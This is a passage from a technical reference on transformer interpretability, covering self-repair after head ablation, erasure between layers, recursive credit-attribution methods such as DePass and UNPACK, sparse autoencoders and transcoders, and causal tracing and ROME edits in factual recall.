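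Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in every model family tested. The repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still lowered the logit on average. For the same head, repair could vary from almost nothing on one token to more than the head's direct effect on another, in which case ablation improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia-410M with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear correlation with the change in the logit after ablation. An analyst therefore can't correct ablation results by assuming a fixed rate of repair.

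Part of the repair came from a few MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most in the last MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that responded most were usually erasing neurons that subtracted less after the ablation. However, picking the largest response out of 11,008 neurons makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last MLP changed slightly, and that these changes largely cancelled out. The leading neurons also differed between prompts.

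### Repair through the normalization scale

Some heads showed self-repair even though no attention layer or MLP came after them. The only thing left that could respond was the final normalization. Let S be its scale before the ablation and S′ its scale afterwards. If only the head's write changes, and we ignore constant terms, Rushing and Nanda's formula is equivalent to the one for removing a write from the final state, but uses the ratio of the two scales:

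```
Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE
```

When the ablation shortens the state, S/S′ is greater than one and the first term amplifies the other components' contributions. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, a head contributes 0.2 of it, and removing the head shrinks the scale so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts about 0.2, so the correct logit rises by about 0.1 even though the head's contribution to it was positive.

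Zero ablation is especially likely to reduce the normalization scale, because it removes a write from the residual stream without replacing it. Substituting a write from another prompt restores some of the missing length. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation reduced the scale on all the selected tokens, while substituting output from other text reduced it on 91%. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization scale. The same change of scale caused the gap that Baroni and colleagues measured between DLA and direct effect.

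Normalization's share of the repair is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe their estimate of around 30% as a share of the repair, but they measured it as a share of the head's direct effect. If normalization restored 30% of a head's direct effect and all mechanisms together restored 60%, normalization would account for half of the repair.

Before averaging, they also clip values to between 0% and 100%, which can create an apparent effect out of noise. If normalization restored 60% on half the tokens and made the loss 60% worse on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the method would report 30%. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

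*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact accounting in which normalization had a smaller part. They ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL on the names task and measured the logit difference. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

An exact accounting can still count a component's response as normalization. In the two-coordinate example, zeroing attention's write lowers the output by 0.216, while its DLA is 0.566, so self-repair is 0.350. The MLP writes nothing along the first coordinate, so all 0.350 counts as normalization. But if we hold the MLP's write fixed, the output falls by 0.506, so self-repair is only 0.060. The other 0.290 comes from the MLP copying a smaller number, which shortens the state.

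### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented erasure in detail in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. To track how much of a write survives in later states, they used

```
projection ratio = (state · write) / |write|²
```

A ratio of 1 means that the write is fully present, and 0 means that nothing of it remains along its own direction. For head 2 of layer 0 (counting layers and heads from zero), the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 91% of the original write.

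Opposing writes alone don't establish erasure, since both could be responses to something else. To test for erasure, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the layer 0 head's write from the input that the six heads use to compute their value vectors, and left it in place everywhere else. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the six heads remove the write largely because they read it.

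DLA still gives the original write full credit after later heads erase it, because the write remains a term in the residual sum. The erasing heads get credit of the opposite sign. Janiak and colleagues compared these scores on 30 text samples, using the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the layer 0 head's score.

They then built four prompts to expose the problem. One describes something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicts "bottom". DLA gives the layer 0 head a sizeable score for favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score hardly changed, while the scores of other leading heads changed a great deal. The layer 0 head writes much the same thing whatever the text, so it can't be using the sentence to choose "bottom".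 They picked words whose unembedding directions matched the head's usual output, so these prompts show how badly DLA can mislead but don't measure how often this happens.

In GELU-4L, attention heads did both the writing and the erasing, so a single DLA total for all attention layers would include both effects, which offset each other. In Chinchilla, late MLPs opposed what attention layers had written, so separate totals make attention look more helpful, and the MLPs more harmful, than either would look if the other were absent.

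### Erasure in larger models

Partial erasure appears to be common in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each block's attention and MLP together add to the residual stream with what the next block adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring blocks tended to write in partly opposite directions, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2. Blocks further apart did not oppose each other, and GPT-2 and Phi lacked the pattern.

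A value of −0.2 is far from what chance would produce between vectors with thousands of coordinates, but it indicates much weaker erasure than in GELU-4L. If the two writes have the same length, the second removes 20% of the first.

Patrawala and colleagues tested for a causal link by scaling one block's write in the next block's input, from zero to twice its normal size. The next block's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the write, some blocks wrote in the missing vector's direction. The same block can therefore erase part of a write in normal operation and replace part of it after an ablation. MLPs seem to do most of the erasing, since their writes opposed those of both the preceding attention layer and the preceding MLP.

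*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found similar evidence in Llama 3.1 70B. It compared each sublayer's output with the residual stream and found that most layers in the first half tend to oppose what is already there. This shows that the sublayers remove existing content, but not which component wrote it.

Both studies found erasure mainly in early and middle layers, so DLA scores are more suspect for early writes than for late ones. But the studies measured directions in the stream rather than logits, so it remains unclear how much erasure distorts DLA in these models. Reversal by the next block can't explain all self-repair, because self-repair occurs in GPT-2 without it.

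### Backup or released opposition

Rushing and Nanda suggest that models can repair ablation damage, even though they never encounter it in normal use, because several heads can often perform the same task. In their account, an early head performs the task and also removes the signal that it still needs doing. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. To support this, they gave the backup name movers the state that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names. They also note that some basic kinds of head don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against a general rule.

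Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components always respond in proportion to an earlier signal, and that ablation reveals this response rather than switching on a backup. They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and at each step measured the effect of later units, such as single neurons.

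Most responses followed a nearly straight line, whereas a backup that switches on after a loss should show a jump. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the earlier signal. Lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's names circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least within the normal range of activations, but weaker evidence that all compensation is released opposition. A unit that contributes nothing in the clean run and steadily more as the signal fades would also produce a straight line with a negative slope, but in the toy model that is self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their units because they promote or suppress truth-related words, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

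In their tests, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited, far less than one would expect from Rushing and Nanda's figure. Much of the gap may be due to the different interventions, since giving one or two neurons the values they have on a closely matched prompt probably changes the length of the state much less than ablating a whole head does.

### What a small ablation effect can mean

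If ablating a component barely changes the output, the component may be unimportant. It may also be redundant, because another component already supplies the same information to later layers. Or it may matter a great deal in the intact model, with self-repair or erasure hiding its contribution. To tell these apart, the experimenter can repeat the ablation while holding later components and the final normalization scale at their clean values:

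| Explanation | Effect with later components free | Effect with later components held | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimportant | small | small | ablating it together with similar components does little harm |
| Redundant | small | small | ablating it together with its duplicate does more harm |
| Repaired | small | large | later components contribute more after the ablation |
| Erased | small | large | later components oppose it in the clean run |

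Gupta and colleagues used a version of this test on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated heads that retrieve the correct name, choosing enough to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads and two copy-suppressing heads at their clean outputs:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference, heads free | Fall, heads held |
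|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

In the smallest model, ordinary ablation of the retrieval heads slightly improved the result, so they looked useless. Holding the other heads fixed revealed a loss almost as large as the contribution removed. In the largest model, later changes offset only about a third of the loss. One reason is that the largest model has less suppression to release. Its copy-suppressing heads normally subtract an amount equal to 5% of the final logit difference, compared with about 25% in the smallest model. Backup heads still helped in the 12B model, but together they restored less.

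When heads are held at their outputs from an intact run, the measured drop may not equal the contribution removed. Gupta and colleagues held only selected heads, so other components could still respond. Holding heads also combines intact outputs with a damaged state, and this combination may never occur in normal use. The test is therefore better for showing that later components masked a loss than for measuring how much they masked.

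## Tracing credit back to the components that supplied the input

Direct logit attribution (DLA) credits whichever component wrote the answer into the residual stream last, even if that component only copied or transformed what an earlier one had written. Recursive attribution instead divides a component's credit among the earlier writes that made up its input, then divides their shares in the same way.

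The two-coordinate example shows the difference if we read the second coordinate of the final state instead of the first. The output is then 4 / 3.536 = 1.131, and DLA gives most of it to the MLP. But the MLP only copied a 3, of which the embedding had supplied 1 and attention 2. Passing the MLP's credit back in those proportions gives:

| | Embedding | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0.283 | 0 | 0.849 |
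| after one step back | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0 |

Attention took its write from another position, so the next step would pass its 0.566 to whichever components wrote the state there.

### Holding the nonlinear parts fixed

An exact split requires each component's output to be a sum of separate effects, one for each earlier write. Attention weights, normalization scales and activation functions prevent this because they depend on the state as a whole. Recursive methods therefore run the model once, record these quantities and treat them as constants. Let c_kj be what component k wrote at position j, and s_j the normalization scale there. The part of a head's output at position i that comes from this write is then

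```
A_ij · W_O · W_V · c_kj / s_j
```

For an MLP neuron with input weights w and activation a, the simplest rule divides the activation in proportion to each write's effect on the neuron's input:

```
a · (w · c_k) / (w · x)
```

where x is the state that the MLP reads. Relevance patching uses the same ratio of output to input.

The analyst also has to decide where to stop tracing. If the recursion continues to the start of the model, all the credit ends up at the token embeddings, apart from any that goes to biases. Attention layers and MLPs then only pass credit along, and the same credit can pass through several of them, so the amounts for different components do not add up to the output. To compare attention with the MLPs, the analyst must either stop at a chosen layer or report how much credit passes through each component without treating the figures as shares of the output.

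### ALTI-Logit, DePass and UNPACK

Three methods apply this idea. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which traces attention's contributions back to the input tokens. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead splits a state into parts, such as one for each token or head, and carries each part forward through the model separately. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduced UNPACK, which works backward from the DLA scores and records the route each portion of credit takes.

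| | ALTI-Logit | DePass | UNPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held constant | attention weights, normalization scales | attention weights, normalization scales, MLP activations | attention weights, normalization scales, MLP activations |
| Credit for an MLP's write | split by neuron, but not passed back to tokens | split by a softmax over the parts of the MLP's input | split in proportion to each write's effect on the neuron's input |
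| Credit for a head's write | goes to the states it copied from | goes to the parts it copied from | goes equally to the sources of its values, keys and queries |
| What adds up | attention's contribution to the logit | the full state and the logit | the logit, except where contributions cancel |

ALTI-Logit first splits each attention layer's contribution by the position the layer read from, then estimates how much of each position's state came from each input token. Suppose the states at two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the word "time", and the token "upon" supplied half of the first state and a quarter of the second. "Upon" gets 5 + 1 = 6 logits. However, these proportions describe each state as a whole. If the part of the first state that promotes "time" came entirely from a different token, "upon" would still get 5 logits for that state.

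Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring token was the one the grammar depends on. In "The grandfathers of Diana drink", for example, "grandfathers" explains why the verb is not "drinks". They averaged the reciprocal of the relevant token's rank, so a score of 1 means it always came first. On such sentences, ALTI-Logit scored 0.949 in GPT-2 small. A version that assumed each position's state contained only its own token scored 0.802, and a random ranking scored 0.488.

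Tracing credit back also helped when the relevant word was about 16 tokens away (0.566 against 0.454). When the relevant word came immediately before the prediction, the simpler version usually did better. On sentences that test where "ever" can appear, ALTI-Logit scored 0.417, worse than random. The test also assumes the model relies on the same word a grammarian would, but the model could rely on another cue.

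DePass gives exact sums, but its rule for MLPs doesn't divide credit in proportion to what each part of the input contributes. For each neuron, it computes the dot product of every part of the input with the neuron's input weights, then turns these numbers into shares with a softmax. In the two-coordinate example, the embedding and attention contribute 1 and 2 to the MLP's input, so the softmax gives them 27% and 73% instead of a third and two-thirds. Another part with a dot product of zero would still get 9%.

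This rule also makes the scores depend on how finely the analyst divides the input. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the separate scores of the three tokens in the surname "Darrieus" add up to 6.05. When the researchers treated the name as one part from the start, it scored 4.12. A proportional rule would have given the same total both ways.

Hong and colleagues call the rule heuristic, and they chose the softmax because it performed better than a proportional split. When they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores from factual prompts for Llama-2-7B, the correct answer's probability fell by 80.8% with the softmax and by 59.4% with the proportional split.

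Hong and colleagues also gave models false information before a question, then used DePass to find and remove the tokens that contributed most to a direction associated with untruthful text. In Llama-2-7B, the false information lowered accuracy on one dataset from 57.5% to 10.2%. Removing those tokens raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that removed the tokens whose own states looked untruthful. DePass did better in 10 of 12 comparisons across six models. This is good evidence that tracing content to its source is useful, though it tests credit given to tokens and not to attention or MLPs. In separate tests, they disabled heads and neurons in order of DePass score, and accuracy fell more sharply than with rankings based on gradients or activation size.

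A recursive score for a single logit has the same weakness as DLA. For the prompt "The capital of France is", DePass attributes 8.94 of the logit for "Paris" to "capital" and 5.06 to "France". But it also attributes 6.00 of the logit for "known", another possible continuation, to "capital" and 1.80 to "France". "Capital" therefore contributes 2.94 to the difference between the two logits and "France" contributes 3.26, which makes "France" the most important token for choosing "Paris" over "known".

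### When positive and negative contributions cancel

UNPACK uses the proportional rule, which becomes unstable when earlier writes oppose one another. If one write raises a neuron's input by 3 and another lowers it by 2, their shares of the net change are 300% and −200%. Repeating such steps can produce scores much larger than the logit.

Chen and colleagues therefore require the divisor to be at least 80% of the sum of the absolute contributions. In this example the divisor becomes 4 instead of 1, and the shares become 75% and −50%. These add up to 25%, so three-quarters of the credit is lost in one step. The minimum takes effect whenever the smaller of the positive and negative totals exceeds a tenth of the absolute sum, which is probably common.

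In a test that removed input tokens in order of their scores, UNPACK's ranking was no better than chance on 15 short prompts when no minimum was set. The ranking worked well with any minimum of 20% or more, with no clear trend above 20%. UNPACK thus gives up exact sums to get useful rankings, whereas DePass keeps exact sums by using a different rule for the MLP.

### Contribution and causal effect

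Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by path patching in GPT-2 small. In this circuit, earlier heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name through their queries. Over 100 prompts, UNPACK always found these earlier heads among the inputs to the name movers' queries, with a median rank of 1. Among the inputs to the keys, it found them only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. It also recovered two other connections from the circuit, through the correct type of input, in at least 95% of cases.

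These rankings left out layer 0 (counting from zero), which dominated them when included. One layer 0 head received 13.3% of the credit passed back from the name movers. The top-scoring head among those that steer the name movers away from the repeated name received 1.5%. Chen and colleagues then used prompts with no repeated name to suppress. The steering head's credit fell to 0.6%, but the layer 0 head's credit was almost unchanged at 13.6%. Like the head that made DLA results misleading in GELU-4L, this layer 0 head contributes about the same amount whatever the task.

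Researchers therefore still need to compare prompts when they use recursion. Recursion finds where the content of a write came from, including content present in every text, while activation patching responds only to what differs between two runs. Comparing UNPACK's scores on matched prompts makes the method more like activation patching, but suitable prompts aren't always available. Chen and colleagues had none for a second task, in which GPT-2 completes a range of years. On that task, the components that earlier research had identified ranked near the top only after Chen and colleagues excluded layer 0.

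Chen and colleagues ran another test on larger models, using Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored how strongly each write affected later attention scores or MLP inputs. They then subtracted the write from the inputs to all later attention layers, or all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the drop in prediction quality averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. This supports splitting a component's input into separate writes, but it does not test the recursion, because the scores do not pass credit back through more than one component.

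### Do attention and MLP shares combine correctly?

If a method holds every nonlinear part fixed, the shares it measures across attention and across the MLP combine exactly into the share across the whole layer. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) tests how well these shares combine when the nonlinear parts can change. Its method, Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, applies integrated gradients within each layer, starting from a chosen baseline vector.

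One experiment measured how much each input token contributed to each token's output vector in each layer of BERT-base. It measured these shares directly and also in two stages, first from the input to each attention head's output and then from there to the end of the layer. The shares from the two stages were multiplied, and the products were added over the heads. The direct shares and the two-stage shares each sum to one, and the distance between the two sets would be zero if they matched.

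Over 1,700 sentences, the smallest average distance was 0.214 when the baseline in the direct measurement was the vector of the token whose output was being explained, and 0.769 when the baseline was zero. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across these baselines, but the setup suggests a reason for the gap. The two-stage version does not count what a token passes to itself through the residual connection. The token-vector baseline removes this contribution from the direct measurement too, while the zero baseline leaves it in.

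Even a distance of 0.214 is hard to judge because the study reports no chance level. Two sets of shares with no token in common, each spread evenly over 25 tokens, would be only 0.28 apart.

The second stage also measures more than the MLP, because it includes the attention output matrix, both residual additions and both normalizations. Unlike the decoder-only models in this reference, BERT lets attention look at later tokens. It also normalizes the running vector itself after each addition, so its states are not plain sums of writes. The test shows that separately measured shares need not combine, but it does not estimate the mismatch in a model such as GPT-2 or Llama.

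### Learned features and the place where they were learned

A whole attention layer or MLP does many unrelated things, so researchers often trace credit between smaller units called features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each vector as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a feature, and many correspond to recognizable concepts. What a feature can show about credit depends on which vectors the network learned from:

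| Learned from | What an active feature shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| states | content present at this point | which component wrote it |
| one sublayer's writes | content that the sublayer added | where the sublayer got it |
| an MLP's input and output | what the MLP responded to and what it added | what attention did |

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for Gemma 2, includes some trained on residual stream states. The blog post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* uses the 16,000 features of one of these SAEs, from layer 12, to study the attention heads in layer 13. It traces how these heads use the features, but does not identify which earlier components produced them.

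DePass can trace a state feature back to tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature for climate change had an activation of 15.7 at the word "change". DePass attributed 16.5 of this to the preceding word, "climate", and 0.6 to "change" itself, while other tokens lowered the total.

To match a state feature to its source sublayer, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) trains SAEs on the states at every layer of a model. It splits the connection between two features in neighbouring layers into three parts: one that passes through attention, which it also splits by head, one that passes through the MLP, and one that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The three-way split separates a feature that a sublayer has just written from one that was already there. However, the MLP part relies on gradients, so it may hold only close to the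 particular prompt.

They preferred this to training SAEs on attention outputs because reconstruction errors in the writes accumulate in the residual stream from layer to layer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had tried attention-output SAEs in *Progress on Attention* and found them moderately useful. The features showed the layer and position where attention had acted, but they were often easy to guess from the rest of the analysis.

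Transcoders, the third type in the table, read an MLP's input and predict its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a cross-layer version to trace computations in Anthropic's models. Each feature reads the state at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If the MLP in layer 12 writes the answer, the analysis may credit a feature that read the state in layer 5. This shortens chains of MLPs but changes what "the MLP in layer 12" means in the results. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, describes a library for open models that initially used a separate transcoder for each layer, so that each feature contributed to the predicted output of only one MLP.

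Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which were chosen from those where the original was right but not very confident. To analyse a single prompt, they added the transcoder's errors back in and held attention weights and normalization scales fixed, so that the output matched the original model's exactly. The error terms have no inputs in this analysis, so credit that reaches them cannot be traced further back. An exact match also does not guarantee that the original model reached its answer in the same way as the replacement.

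Jermyn and colleagues extended transcoders to attention. Their multitoken transcoder reads the states at all positions before a layer. Each of its features detects content at one position and moves it to others, using a learned combination of the attention patterns of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that attention features are often spread over several heads, so crediting one head can be misleading. They describe these results as preliminary.

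The kind of features the transcoder learned also depended on which output it predicted. When it predicted the state after the whole layer, many features acted only on the current token, as an MLP does, but far fewer did when it predicted only the attention output.

### Why a head attended where it did

Holding attention weights fixed shows what a head moved from a position, but not why it attended there. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where 1945 is option B. The earlier analysis traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the "B" token in the list of options. This correctly describes what attention copied, but leaves out whatever identified 1945 as the right answer. They say this omission makes the analysis useless for many prompts.

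The choice can change the numbers considerably. In the names task, Chen and colleagues used two closely related methods to measure how much the second mention of a name seemed to support repeating that name. CP-LRP, which holds attention patterns fixed, gave the second mention 26.2% of the positive credit, while AttnLRP, which passes credit through the patterns, gave it 2.1%. The lower figure fits the known circuit better, since the second mention works partly by changing where the name movers attend. However, there is no independently correct value, and UNPACK's own figure was 7.3%.

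One reply is to treat the problem as two separate questions. Ameisen and colleagues follow Elhage and colleagues in first explaining the output for a given attention pattern, and leaving the pattern itself for a separate analysis. That second step is possible because a head's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two sums. If q_a and k_b are the query and key vectors that come from individual writes or features, then

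```
score = (Σ_a q_a) · (Σ_b k_b) = Σ_a Σ_b (q_a · k_b)
```

apart from a constant scaling factor. Each term gives the contribution of one pair. With this method, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads involved in the multiple-choice question tend to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature.

Researchers tested another case by intervention. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The researchers removed a feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of the important heads, but didn't change the information those heads copied. The model then predicted generic aunt names. To get this effect, they had to change about 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed. They suspect that the other heads were compensating for the change, as in self-repair.

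Some similar work does not rely on SAEs. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that components write into tokens and that cause heads to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores among features in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. But explaining a token's score only partly explains its attention weight, because the softmax makes the weight depend on the other tokens' scores too. A head may attend to a token mainly because the others scored low, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such cases by hand.

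UNPACK includes the sources of attention patterns in the recursion. It sends a third of a head's credit to the writes behind its values, a third to those behind its keys and a third to those behind its queries, a split set by convention rather than measured. UNPACK also divides the credit using pre-softmax scores, so a write that raises every position's score equally can receive credit even though the softmax cancels its effect. This may be one reason layer 0 heads score so highly on every prompt.

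Activation functions raise the same objection. Suppose a neuron passes on its input only if the input exceeds 2.5, and that the embedding supplies 1 and attention 2. The neuron outputs 3, and the proportional rule gives a third of the credit to the embedding and two-thirds to attention. Yet removing either one would switch the neuron off, so in an ablation each would appear responsible for the whole output. Ameisen and colleagues tested their analysis by changing features and comparing the effects with its predictions. They report that the two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

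## Attention or MLP: what causal tracing credits in factual recall

A language model can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Since 2022, researchers have used most of the methods described so far to test whether attention layers or MLPs supply such facts. In GPT-style models, the evidence suggests that MLPs contribute more at the subject's name and attention contributes more at the end of the prompt. How much credit each gets depends on the experiment, and researchers disagree about Qwen models.

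### Noise, restoration and windows

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise. Meng, Bau and colleagues used 1,000 factual prompts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. For each prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of token embeddings. They then restored some of the clean activations and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back.

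The noise lowered the average probability from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single sublayer's write had a negligible effect, so they restored the writes of ten neighbouring layers at once. The largest average recoveries were:

| Restored activation | Position | Recovery (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| one state, layer 15 | last subject token | 8.7 |
| ten MLP writes, around layer 17 | last subject token | 6.6 |
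| ten attention writes | last subject token | 1.6 |
| ten attention writes, around layer 32 | last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

The first row shows that one vector at the end of the subject's name holds enough information to recover almost half of the lost probability. This result can't separate attention's contribution from that of the MLPs, because both write to the restored state. But the paper's appendix gives a probability of 15.0% after this restoration, a rise of only 6.5 points, so restoring the state may have worked no better than restoring the MLP window.

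The gap between 6.6 and 1.6 points is the main evidence for the MLPs, but restoration gives more credit to components late in a chain, as in the imaginary "Nobel Peace" circuit. A restored MLP write already reflects the clean embedding and clean attention writes, while a restored attention write is added to a state that still contains the noisy embedding. The MLPs' outputs are evidently closer to the final answer, but attention may have supplied much of their input.

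The averages also hide differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best window and position separately for each fact, MLP writes raised the probability to 23.6% and attention writes to 19.4%. The last subject token is also not always the important one. For "Windows Media Player", restoring activations at "Windows" recovered the manufacturer, but restoring them at the last word did not.

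### Cutting a sublayer out of the path

Meng and colleagues tested the MLPs more directly with a severed-path control. They restored a state at the last subject token while holding that token's MLP writes in later layers at their noisy values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one from higher layers worked almost as well as it did without the MLP writes held. Holding the attention writes instead did not produce this difference between layers. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

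The MLP result is strong evidence that an early state is useful only if the MLPs can respond to it. The attention result is weaker, because attention at this position may mainly collect the earlier parts of the name. The restored state already contains whatever attention had collected by that layer in the clean run. After that layer, the other subject tokens are still noisy, so attention can collect little clean information from them, whether or not the experimenter holds its writes fixed.

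In the two-coordinate example, attention's write accounts for the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs, yet this control would show no role for attention at either resid_mid or resid_pre. Restoring resid_mid recovers the full output, and severing attention afterwards changes nothing because resid_mid already includes attention's write. Restoring resid_pre recovers nothing, with or without attention.

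### Changing the corruption, the metric and the window

Noisy embeddings are unlike anything in a model's training data, so Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP experiment with a more natural corruption in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They used 145 pairs of prompts for GPT-2 XL and replaced the subject with a similar one of the same length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

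When the subject was corrupted with noise, restoring five neighbouring MLP writes at the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16. When the subject's name was replaced with another, the peak barely stood out. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced names, across all the window sizes and metrics tested. Meng and colleagues had found similar patterns with several kinds of corruption, but all of these corruptions used noise.

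Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from the names task in GPT-2 small. The name mover heads normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers added noise to the second mention of the repeated name, these heads gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference when the researchers had replaced a name, but only about half of it when they had added noise.

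The two corruptions also remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum preserves what the two have in common, such as being European landmarks, while noise removes that too. So the weaker peak doesn't show that the original one was an artifact, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it was. In some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave a sharper MLP peak than noise did.

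Changing the metric moved credit between tokens. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| replaced name | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When noise was used for corruption and the effect was measured by logit difference, the middle tokens of the name received more credit than the last one. So the claim that recall is concentrated at the end of the name depends partly on measuring probability.

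Restoring several layers together also enlarges the peak. With the original noise and probability metric, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers had peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. Measuring in probability can produce this excess even if the layers act independently. In the earlier example of two sublayers that each raise an answer's logit by 3, either one alone adds 25 percentage points to the answer's probability, but both together add 86, which is 1.7 times the sum of their separate effects.

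However, in their other settings too, including those that used logit differences, Zhang and Nanda usually found a window effect at least 20% larger than the sum. They suggest that restoring a window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, or that the layers perform a computation together. In either case, the peak should be credited to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

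### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing facts in the model's weights. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that the subject's name produces a new output vector, chosen to make the model give a different answer. In GPT-2 XL they edited layer 18, near the centre of the traced region. On one benchmark, 99.8% of edits produced the new answer.

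If a fact is stored where causal tracing finds it, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 facts in GPT-J. They traced each fact by restoring windows of five MLP layers and taking the largest effect over all tokens. They then edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer.

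At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there. The correlation was close to zero at most layers. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect could account for some of this result. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task closely resembled causal tracing, with the model learning to give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

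Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing shows where representations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. An edit at one layer may override information that the model gathers at several others. A successful edit therefore does not confirm that the original fact was stored at that layer.

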